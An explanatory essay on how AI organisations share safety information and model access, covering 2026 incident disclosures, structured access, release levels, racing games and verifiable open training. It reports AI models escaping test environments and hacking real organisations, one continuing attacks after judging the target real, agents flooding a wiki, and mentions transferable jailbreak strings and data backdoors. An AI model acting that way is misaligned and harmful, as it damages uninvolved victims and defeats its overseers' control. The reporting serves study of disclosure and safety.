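# Cooperation on AI safety without open-sourcing every model

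## What AI organisations can share, and with whom

Cooperation on AI safety means that organisations that build, test and regulate artificial intelligence give one another the information and access they need to find dangers and fix them. A developer can do this without publishing the model. Publishing a model means at least putting its weights online. Weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. People disagree most about how much to share when the models are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which are built by frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

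In July 2026 Anthropic had to decide at short notice whom to tell about a dangerous failure. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models broke out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Within a day it had found three cases in which its model Claude had broken into the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the cause to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, when in fact it did. The model was also at fault, because Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three versions involved, continued attacking after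 concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July and told the public, including its rivals and regulators, on 30 July. It could have told nobody, as the first two victims it reached had noticed nothing. It also urged other developers to search their own records and opened talks with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, about a review with access to all the transcripts.

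Other developers had the same problem and handled it differently. On 5 August, Meta announced a break-in by one of its models (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Two days later, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). Google did not confirm until 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Google had contacted the companies, and Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google did not think the hacks required public disclosure.

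Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the incidents at four developers all came from one vendor's badly configured test environment, which the staggered announcements obscured. The incidents therefore mostly show how developers manage a supplier, rather than what models can do, as four separate losses of control would have shown.

AI companies can also stay silent about an incident until somebody else discovers it. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites, a day after independent researchers reported roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had signed a European Union code of practice with reporting deadlines for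 security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki episode fits neither category cleanly. Later that month OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and set itself deadlines of six business days for a case that is ready to publish, twelve for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards existed.

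### The parties

Developers know the most about their models and have the most to lose by sharing what they know. Regulators can require them to provide information. Government testing institutes, the best known being the UK AI Security Institute, run their own experiments but depend largely on developers for access. Developers do grant this access. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK institute ran Claude Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards against hacking and deliberately gave it internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

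Independent evaluators such as METR and Irregular assess models from outside the company, though Irregular does this as a supplier to developers. Academics contribute research methods and usually publish their findings. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) suggests that developers let academics study the inner workings of a private model without giving them the model file.

Downstream users are the businesses that build products on a model and the people who use those products. A flaw in the model can also affect people who never chose to use it. In one of the July cases, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including one belonging to a security company that Claude had not targeted.

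### What there is to share

An AI model has more separable parts than an ordinary program. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists these parts and what each allows an outsider to do. It covers the first four items below and touches on the next two.

- Weights do nothing alone. Together with the architecture, which is the code that specifies the model's structure, they let anyone run the model or retrain it at very low computing cost.
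- Code comes in two main sorts. Training code builds the model and inference code runs the finished one. Outsiders can easily write their own inference code, so withholding it protects little.
- Training data shows what went into the model. With the training code and enough computing power, an outsider could use it to build a similar one.
- Training methods include the settings that a developer found by expensive trial and error, and know-how that sits only in engineers' heads.
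- Test results range from a headline score to the full transcripts of what a model did.
- Safety methods are the filters, monitoring and training techniques that developers use to prevent harm, such as the instructions they give to people who rate a model's answers.
- A flaw report describes a weakness, whether or not anyone has yet come to harm. It may concern somebody else's product: OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports holes that it finds in other people's software.
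- An incident report describes something that has happened, such as the break-ins of 2026.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts of a system into three groups: those that give access to the model itself, those that help outsiders analyse its risks, and those that help outsiders replicate it. The groups overlap. For example, training data helps auditors look for bias but also helps competitors build a copy, which is one reason developers withhold it.

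Reports of flaws in AI models often don't reach all the developers who need them. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say that many independent researchers report nothing, because they lack legal protection and a channel, or tell only one developer when the flaw affects several. Seger and colleagues describe a flaw that affected several developers. Researchers used two downloadable models to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful commands when added to a request. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so a report to only one of those companies would have left the others exposed. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone affected.

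What to share and with whom are separate choices, and most combinations have a precedent. A developer can publish a detailed incident report and keep its model weights private, or release the weights and say little about the training data.

| | A government body or vetted evaluator | Another company | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards, as Anthropic relates | OpenAI let approved firms build on its language model GPT-3, an early case that Shevlane discusses | The research collective EleutherAI released every component of its model GPT-J, as Solaiman notes |
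| Test records and results | Anthropic discussed giving METR all its transcripts | Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests together with Irregular | Anthropic included two hacking benchmarks in its public report on Mythos 5 |
| Flaw and incident reports | Signatories of the EU code face deadlines for reporting serious harm, according to The Next Web | OpenAI tells software vendors about weaknesses in their products | Anthropic published its account of the three break-ins |

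### Two meanings of interoperability

A test report is of little use to a recipient whose rules require different information. People who work on this problem discuss it as one of interoperability, a word engineers already use in another sense. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines both senses. Technical interoperability is the connection of systems, services or platforms so that they can work together. Regulatory interoperability is deliberate overlap and consistency between rules, as when several countries write the same standard into their law.

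Governance interoperability is slightly broader than regulatory interoperability. It is the degree to which evidence, tests and reports produced under one organisation's or country's rules can be used under another's. Two countries could have quite different laws and still accept the same laboratory's findings. A modest example is the governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May, which addresses both California's law on frontier AI and the EU code, so the company does not have to write two explanations. California and the EU may still draw different conclusions from it.

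The literature uses "interoperability" for both regulatory and technical compatibility. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the fit between national rules, and compares those of China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. *Position* (2026) calls for governing AI through technical interoperability protocols modelled on international standards for information security and product safety. Each kind can support the other. If every developer used the same form for flaw reports, a regulator in one country could more easily use a report written for another. But even when systems can exchange data, the authorities responsible for them may refuse to recognise each other's tests.

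### The release gradient and structured access

The older debate is about sharing the model itself. In software, "open source" has had a fixed definition since 1998, and a program either meets it or does not. Developers can release the parts of an AI model separately, so Solaiman replaced the yes-or-no question with six levels of access and illustrated them with systems announced between 2018 and 2022.

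The most closed option is to let nobody outside the developer use the system, as Google did when it announced its image generator Imagen. Staged release is more open. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it studied possible harms. Hosted access lets people type into a service and read what comes back, as ChatGPT does. An application programming interface, or API, lets outside programs send requests to a model on the developer's servers. This gives researchers more scope, and some versions allow fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Other developers let people download the model, as Meta did with OPT-175B. The most open option is to publish everything, as was done with BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in the open. Each step towards openness makes outside audits and community research easier but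 the risks harder to control.

Staged release differs from the other levels because it is a timetable that could pass through any of them. The developer can also lose control of it. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and Seger and colleagues note that the weights were on the internet a week later. Gated downloads are therefore a weak middle option.

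Shevlane proposed structured access, in which people use a model through a channel that the developer can monitor and withdraw, and that limits who may do what. Discussion in the field had mostly been about which information a developer should publish and which it should withhold. Shevlane observed that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Structured access needs two kinds of control. One governs use, for instance by vetting customers or blocking certain requests. The other stops customers from modifying or copying the model to escape those limits, which is why the method works best when the model stays on the developer's servers.

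The argument for it rests on the claim that a developer cannot share just enough know-how to allow only the good uses. Microsoft researchers once worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate replies. Users who found a substitute for that code online had a fully working chatbot, while the rest had one that could not reply at all. A developer also cannot take information back or stop recipients from passing it on.

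One objection to structured access is that it leaves power with the companies. Shevlane replies that developers could hand decisions about access to others, or that governments could regulate developers. Either is possible, but in early practice OpenAI itself decided who could build on GPT-3, and Solaiman counts such gatekeeping among the things that concentrate power.

### Open-source, open-weight and closed models

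An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its data for others to use, study, modify and share it. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software, released a definition for AI along these lines in October 2024. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) records the main complaint against it, that it requires too little information about the data. Many developers advertise openness but meet only part of the definition, a practice critics call "open-washing". Meta called its LLaMA 2 open source, yet the licence shut out commercial developers with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade using the model's outputs to train other language models.

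LLaMA 2 is better described as an open-weight model, because anyone may download the weights even if the developer restricts or withholds other things. Seger and colleagues call every model with public weights and architecture "open-source", so their warnings about open-sourcing apply to open-weight release. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service its developer runs. Solaiman uses the stricter term "fully closed" for systems that no outsider can use.

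An examiner with black-box access to a model sees only what goes in and what comes out. White-box access also lets the examiner see the model's internal workings. A developer can give a chosen researcher white-box access to a closed model while the public sees only the service.

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed, and the leading developers have stronger ones that they have not released. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) described the Chinese turn to openness when DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 were available on terms close to open source. Anyone can therefore examine the internals of a model a few months behind the frontier, but outsiders need the developer's permission to do the same with the most capable ones.

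## The case for cooperating while keeping some models closed

Supporters argue that AI companies would all be better off if they took more care, but that competition pushes each of them to cut corners. The companies therefore need ways to assure one another that they are being careful, and they can do so by sharing information and granting controlled access, without publishing the weights of their most capable models.

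### Why competitors might cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out the economic argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company normally has reasons to make safe products: customers pay less for dangerous ones, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. They argue that these incentives are weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a neural network is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Regulators could do little in 2019, when hardly any law dealt specifically with AI. The EU and California have since passed such laws, so this part of the argument is now weaker.

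Competition makes the problem worse. Safety testing takes time and money that a company could spend on finishing its next model sooner. If one company cuts its testing, it moves ahead, and its rivals have a reason to cut theirs to catch up. Once they have all done so, they are in much the same order as before but with more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would gain if everyone cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Drug companies are in a hurry too, but Askell and colleagues think they avoid this problem because regulation, lawsuits and the market penalize them for safety failures.

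Cooperating, in this argument, means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work. Companies that do so can still compete on everything else.

The argument assumes that being first is valuable. The first company to market can secure scarce chips, data and staff, and can make it hard for customers to leave. However, a company that arrives later can copy the leader's research and see what customers and regulators want, and some studies have found that arriving later is often better. Askell and colleagues accept that the assumption may be false for AI, in which case companies have less reason to rush. They present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. The argument still applies if the competition never ends, because companies trying to stay ahead feel the same pressure to rush, especially when they are closely matched.

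### A two-company game

A simple game shows what would have to change for companies to gain by being careful. Companies A and B each choose whether to be careful or to race. The payoffs in each cell are invented, with A's listed first.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Company A does better by racing, whatever company B does. If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by racing.

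Now suppose that a company racing alone gets only 2.5, and a company that is careful alone gets 0.5. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will be careful. A's expected payoffs are then:

- Being careful: 3p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 2.5p
- Racing: 2.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 1.5p

The two are equal when p is 0.5, and above that, being careful is the better choice. A company no longer needs to be sure that its rival will be careful, as long as it thinks this is more likely than not.

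Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the game.

- Low Advantage means that a company gains little by racing while its rival is careful. This is the cut from 4 to 2.5, which fines or lawsuits could bring about. On its own, it would make care pay once p exceeded two-thirds.
- Low Exposure means that a careful company loses little if its rival races. This is the rise from 0 to 0.5, which might come from customers who pay more for safe products. Alone it would achieve nothing, since racing would still pay better at every p, but together with the cut to 2.5 it lowers the threshold from two-thirds to a half.
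- High Trust is p itself. It makes no difference in the original game and settles the outcome in the altered one.
- Shared Upside is the payoff when both are careful. Raising it from 3 to 3.5 in the altered game would lower the threshold to a third.
- Shared Downside is the harm that both suffer when both race. If their payoff fell from 1 to 0.75, the threshold would again be a third.

The altered game can still settle into a bad outcome where both companies race, because a company that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and only 0.5 by being careful. Better payoffs make cooperation possible, but the companies also need evidence of how their rivals behave.

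Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward good behaviour and retaliate against bad. Askell and colleagues say that a game played once makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are. But in the game, each company can tell what the other did. A real company may not know whether its rival kept a promise, and two companies may disagree about what the promise required.

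### Evidence from models and an experiment

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) develops a more detailed version of the game. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, they may settle into either racing or holding back, as in the altered game above. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and self-interest alone makes the firms slow down.

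In the two-firm model, restraint becomes harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a strong argument for companies to tell one another, or a common monitor, what their unreleased models can do. They could share test results and keep the weights private. Faster safety research also favours restraint in the two-firm model, though it never rules out racing entirely. In the model, both firms know how large the risk is, which is a weakness because real developers disagree widely about it.

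Shared danger may also fail to restrain anyone if coming second is bad enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the winner gains complete military and economic dominance. If the winner's system fails, the loser suffers the disaster too, so it gains nothing by waiting. The assumption of complete dominance fits some fears about rival states better than it fits companies, which mostly stand to lose customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as a familiar result that competitors underinvest in safety. It separates the contest for first place from two other reasons to hurry, impatience and the fact that others bear part of the harm.

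People playing for money also respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more. Unsafe moves raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

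Players whose maximum was 90% made unsafe moves about as often as those whose maximum was 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, and falling behind also tended to make unsafe moves more likely. The experimenters had not planned these last analyses. The setback also hit one player rather than both, so the experiment does not test Shared Downside. It does support the emphasis on trust, since the opponent's previous move was the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice.

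### What the companies would do

Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies, one of which is to correct false beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. Companies may not know that they share a worry. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, so they raise trust only slightly until someone acts on them.

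Another strategy is for companies to do joint research on problems they all face, for example by developing benchmarks, datasets for safety research and defences against misuse. A company loses less by being careful if it can use a safety technique its rivals helped to develop (Low Exposure). These projects have to comply with competition law, and companies worry that taking part will reveal their product plans.

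They also recommend opening development to oversight. A developer might explain how it decides on releases, let outsiders visit, or pay people who find flaws. It might also open-source a particular system, but they write that "full openness is rarely called for", because some information is private or dangerous. They suggest that companies open up gradually, each responding to the other's last step, so that no company risks much at any step.

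Finally, governments, customers and the industry can penalise careless companies and reward careful ones, for example with public praise or early access to new computing hardware. Voluntary schemes in other industries have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues note that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plants inspect one another, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They suggest this may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions. If so, companies may need government oversight to keep even voluntary promises.

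### What can replace open release

None of these strategies requires a developer to publish its best model. But open release has other purposes, and anyone who argues for keeping some models closed has to explain what would happen to those purposes. In 2023, Seger and colleagues argued that some future models would be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, because nobody can recall weights once they are online. They did not claim this about any existing model. They also went through the benefits of open-sourcing and looked for other ways to get each one.

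The first benefit of a downloadable model is outside scrutiny. Anyone can search it for faults, and a business that finds one can fix it without waiting for the developer. The developer of a closed model can offer rewards for finding simple bugs. OpenAI once tried this with safety failures in ChatGPT, offering prizes of $20,000 in API credit. It received more than 1,500 submissions but learned of few problems that its own testers had missed.

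Some abilities are harder to find because they appear only after someone retrains the model or combines it with other software. Seger and colleagues suggest that developers look for these by giving vetted auditors and researchers a special interface that allows retraining. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, more limited access to test GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model.

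The weakness is that the developer chooses the examiners, so it can pick friendly ones and keep out those likely to embarrass it. It also decides how much they may see, and outsiders often don't know enough about a closed model to ask for the right access. Seger and colleagues recommend that an independent body decide which researchers get in, and that auditors publish their reports or send them to a government. Without such rules, outsiders can examine a closed model only when the developer invites them, which is a poor substitute for the scrutiny that open release allows.

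Open release also speeds up progress, most of all in new applications, because a business can adapt the model and test it thoroughly inside its own product. Ordinary hosted access allows some of this. The language-learning company Duolingo built a tutor on ChatGPT without having the weights. For businesses that need more, Seger and colleagues propose downloads for vetted customers, with a distinctive mark in each copy. Such copies can leak, as LLaMA's did, so a developer cannot rely on this for a model that would be dangerous if it became public.

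Safety researchers who write tests can often work with a model's answers alone, but those who study its internal workings need nearly full access to it. Seger and colleagues thought in 2023 that these researchers lost little by being shut out of the largest models, since their methods did not yet work at that scale. The loss would grow if the methods improved. Few outsiders could afford to build more powerful models, which then cost between $10 million and $100 million to train. People also disagree about whether faster progress in building such models is a benefit.

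A third aim is to spread the gains from AI. People can benefit from a system without operating it. A system that designs drugs might also design poisons, so a few trusted users could run it while everyone gets the medicines. To spread profits, Seger and colleagues suggest taxes, payments to people whose work went into the training data, and a "windfall clause", in which a developer promises to give away part of any enormous profits. They add that open release spreads profits less than it seems to, because the original developer can put volunteers' improvements into its own products. But these substitutes are weak too, since a windfall clause takes effect only when a company earns a substantial share of the world's output, and a tax requires a government willing to impose it. Publishing a model, by contrast, lets other businesses profit from it immediately.

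The last aim is to share control. Open release lets other developers decide how to adapt a model, but it gives the general public little say in which models companies build or what rules they follow, and a company usually decides to release a model without asking anyone. Seger and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, or a trust, governed by a representative sample of the public, that holds a "golden share" able to outvote all other shares in the company. A developer could adopt either while keeping its weights private, and either could give ordinary people more influence than being able to download a model does. But the company would have to agree to give up power, or a government would have to force it to.

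Someone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it on their own machines, with their own private data, even if the developer raises its prices or closes down. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, oppose publishing the weights of frontier models but agree that private local use and less dependence on a few providers are real benefits. No form of structured access can guarantee this continued use, because somebody can always withdraw access, but the ability to withdraw it is also what makes structured access safer than open release.

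### Who controls access

Most of these substitutes are weak because the developer decides who gets access. Two designs would give the decision to a public body.

Under the "regulated source" proposal, a restricted group of organisations would share models and know-how. A regulator would publish standards for organisations and their uses of AI, and any organisation that met them could join. The regulator could also require members to share code and other technical knowledge with one another. A company that raced ahead would then have to share its discoveries, which is a strong form of Low Advantage. The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully but cannot make private companies share their inventions.

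Compulsory sharing is therefore largely untested, and it has drawbacks. Companies that must give away their discoveries have less reason to fund research, including safety research. Each new member that holds a copy of the weights makes a leak more likely. Sharing would also narrow the gap between competitors, and Askell and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be worst when competitors are close. To remove that pressure, the regulator would have to make companies share so quickly that a lead was no longer worth racing for.

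Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Systems for learning would have limited abilities, and anyone could download and use them anonymously. Users of systems for research and business would have to register and identify themselves, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Frontier systems would not be downloadable, and only vetted organisations could use them, through structured access.

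A public body would rate each system on its capability, how independently it can act, how serious the consequences are in its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would decide the system's tier. A moderately capable system that could acquire resources and start other AI agents would therefore move up towards the frontier tier, and its developer could not move it down by calling it educational.

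The ratings would depend mainly on tests for dangerous capabilities, which are still immature, and Toh and Jain set no numerical thresholds of their own. They concede that their scheme would concentrate control of powerful AI. They also expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish theirs anyway, so the scheme would reduce the spread of frontier models but not stop it.

The United States tried a rough version of government-run access in 2026. In June OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. In July CNBC reported that the government was choosing which organisations could use the latest models, a decision developers had previously made (*The Trump administration is now dictating access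 to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases by private companies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty outside the administration about the "trusted partner" programme that gave companies early access.

The US government also restricted an outside tester's access to developers' models. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By 11 October it was reversing a block on British testing, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

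This was very different from the system Toh and Jain have in mind, in which an independent body would apply published criteria. Still, it shows that a government can restrict outside scrutiny just as a company can. The case for public control of access therefore depends on clear admission rules and some protection for foreign testers.

### The 2024 Carnegie statement

By then, many experts had stopped treating openness as a choice between two camps. In April 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, brought together people from AI companies, universities and civil society groups in Bellagio, Italy. Their joint statement, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), lists seven points of emerging agreement. Elizabeth Seger and Irene Solaiman were among the signatories.

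They agreed that it was "no longer accurate or productive" to divide people into "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps, and that open and closed models would both continue to exist. For the vast majority of models released so far, they knew of no harms that outweighed the apparent benefits of broad public access. A few models, mostly future ones, might call for "precautionary friction", meaning that the developer releases them in stages or through structured access while it learns more about the dangers. Developers should base the decision on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, and on marginal benefit.

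The statement supports keeping some models closed, but as an exception that needs a reason. The signatories knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model it clearly should have withheld. They called this judgement tentative, and it covered the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

Bateman and colleagues also left seventeen questions open, including how to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what part governments should play in testing, and how often closed models are safer in practice. On the last question, they found little public information about how many developers monitored their closed models for misuse or how well the monitoring worked.

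## The case for open release as the basis of trust

If outsiders know little about how developers monitor their closed models, they have to rely on what the companies tell them. Defenders of open release think nobody should have to rely on this. When a developer publishes a model, people can check for themselves what it does, and they can keep using it if the developer later changes its mind about releasing it. Defenders of open release think cooperation between companies that keep their models closed only increases the number of organisations that everyone else has to trust.

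Advocates of open release make four arguments, which call for different kinds of openness. They argue that people should be able to check a model without needing permission, that scientists need unchanging models whose internals they can study, that users should not depend on a single supplier, and that a few companies should not control a technology this powerful. Many developers who advertise open models publish the weights but not the training data, and that is enough for some of these purposes but not others.

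### Checking a model without permission

In July 2026 much of the American technology industry signed an open letter in favour of open weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the original version, published on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

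The signatories argue that closing a model does not by itself make it safe. People can still break into or misuse closed models, and the models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If anyone can download a model, many researchers can look for its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with the open-source software that supports most of the internet. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it releases them, but they think defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

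In *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) make a related argument about democratic government. Public decisions have to be open to scrutiny, which is difficult when nobody can tell how a model reached its answer. They think openness about a model and its developers' choices would solve part of this problem.

However, a programmer can read source code to see what a program does, while a model's weights are billions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) support open AI in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, but they point out that researchers without the training data and methods can only observe how a model behaves and cannot verify its developer's safety claims.

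Some developers therefore publish the data too. Ai2 (2026), the non-profit institute behind the OLMo models, publishes so much data that Hugging Face is giving it nearly two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of storage. But nobody can confirm that the published data and code produced the model. A developer could also have trained the model on a few unpublished examples that give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

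In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain why this is so hard to rule out and describe a model they built at the company Gensyn to solve the problem. The obstacle is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only two significant digits. If it adds 4 to 100, it rounds 104 to 100, and adding another 4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 108, which it rounds to 110.

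The chips that train AI models split each sum into parts, and different chips split it differently, which changes the rounding. Someone who follows a published recipe exactly will therefore get slightly different weights from the developer's. They cannot tell whether the difference comes from rounding or from data that the developer kept secret.

Gensyn wrote software that does every sum in the same order on many kinds of hardware. It also fixed the order in which the model saw its training data, and published a digital fingerprint for each of the 80,957 training steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and see whether the fingerprints match. Replaying the whole run on one of Gensyn's chips would take about two and a half years at the speeds it reports, so Gensyn plans for many people to check different steps.

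OPEN-1B shows that complete checking is possible, but only for a small model of 1.6 billion weights, and training was about five times slower than with standard software. Partly for this reason, Gensyn used a tenth as much training data as Ai2 did for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of tests on which Ai2's model averaged 31.9. The software that fixes the order of the sums is also proprietary, even though the project is meant to make trust in companies unnecessary. Auditors can prove this way what went into a model, but not that the model is safe. Any biases in the data remain, although auditors can look for them.

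The table compares what outsiders can do with three kinds of release.

| | Weights only (Qwen, DeepSeek) | Weights, data and code (OLMo, Pythia) | Every training step can be replayed (OPEN-1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, test and alter the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data for the source of a behaviour | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm that the published data produced the model | No | No | Yes |

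Allowing people to check a model also doesn't mean that anyone will. Tan and colleagues say that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because testing for dangers takes steady funding that volunteers and small organisations lack. Developers also make important safety decisions when they choose the training data, long before outsiders see the weights. A defender of open release can reply that nobody outside a closed developer knows whether it spends its larger safety budget well. That is true, but the developer could give outsiders private access, though it could also withdraw that access whenever it wished.

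### Science on models that stay the same

Scientists often use commercial AI models in their experiments without explaining their choice. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude that closed models, as companies now offer them, are generally unsuitable for research that measures a model's performance, compares it with others or explains its behaviour.

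One argument for open release is that a developer can change or withdraw a closed model. Between March and June 2023, the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers shifted by up to 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions tested, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them.

A closed service may also add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to its model. If the service is good at arithmetic, a researcher cannot tell whether the model learned arithmetic or had help. For the same reason, a comparison of two services doesn't show which has the better model.

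Finally, closed services leave out information researchers need. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, but the user normally sees only the words the service picks. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's text is consistent with the physical world, a researcher would compare the probability of "leaves", which is unlikely but possible, with that of "water", which is impossible. Asking the model for these probabilities doesn't work, because it has no direct access to them.

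How much this matters depends on the research. To measure how well a model performs, a scientist needs at least a fixed version of it. To compare two models, the scientist must also be able to separate each from the software around it. Explaining a model's behaviour from its answers requires all of this and the missing probabilities. Studying a model's internal workings is impossible through a closed service. Michaelov and colleagues find that open weights are enough for all of these kinds of research except some studies of internal workings, which also need the training data or code.

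They accept closed models for showing that an AI system can do something at all, and for producing answers that people can verify, such as mathematical proofs. Closed models are also the right choice for studying how widely used products affect people. For other work, they want journals and conferences to reject papers that rely on closed models without dealing with these problems.

Access to a model's weights alone does not make an experiment reliable. If the training data included the test questions, a high score may only show that the model memorised the answers. A researcher who has the weights but not the data cannot rule this out.

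The main difficulty with the scientific argument is that the most capable models are closed, so researchers who refuse to use them will always be studying weaker ones. Michaelov and colleagues reply that if an experiment cannot support reliable conclusions, it is not clear what anyone learns from it. This is persuasive for general claims about how language models work, but less so for safety research, where one demonstration that a widely used model will deceive its users is useful even if nobody can explain it. Michaelov and colleagues accept such demonstrations.

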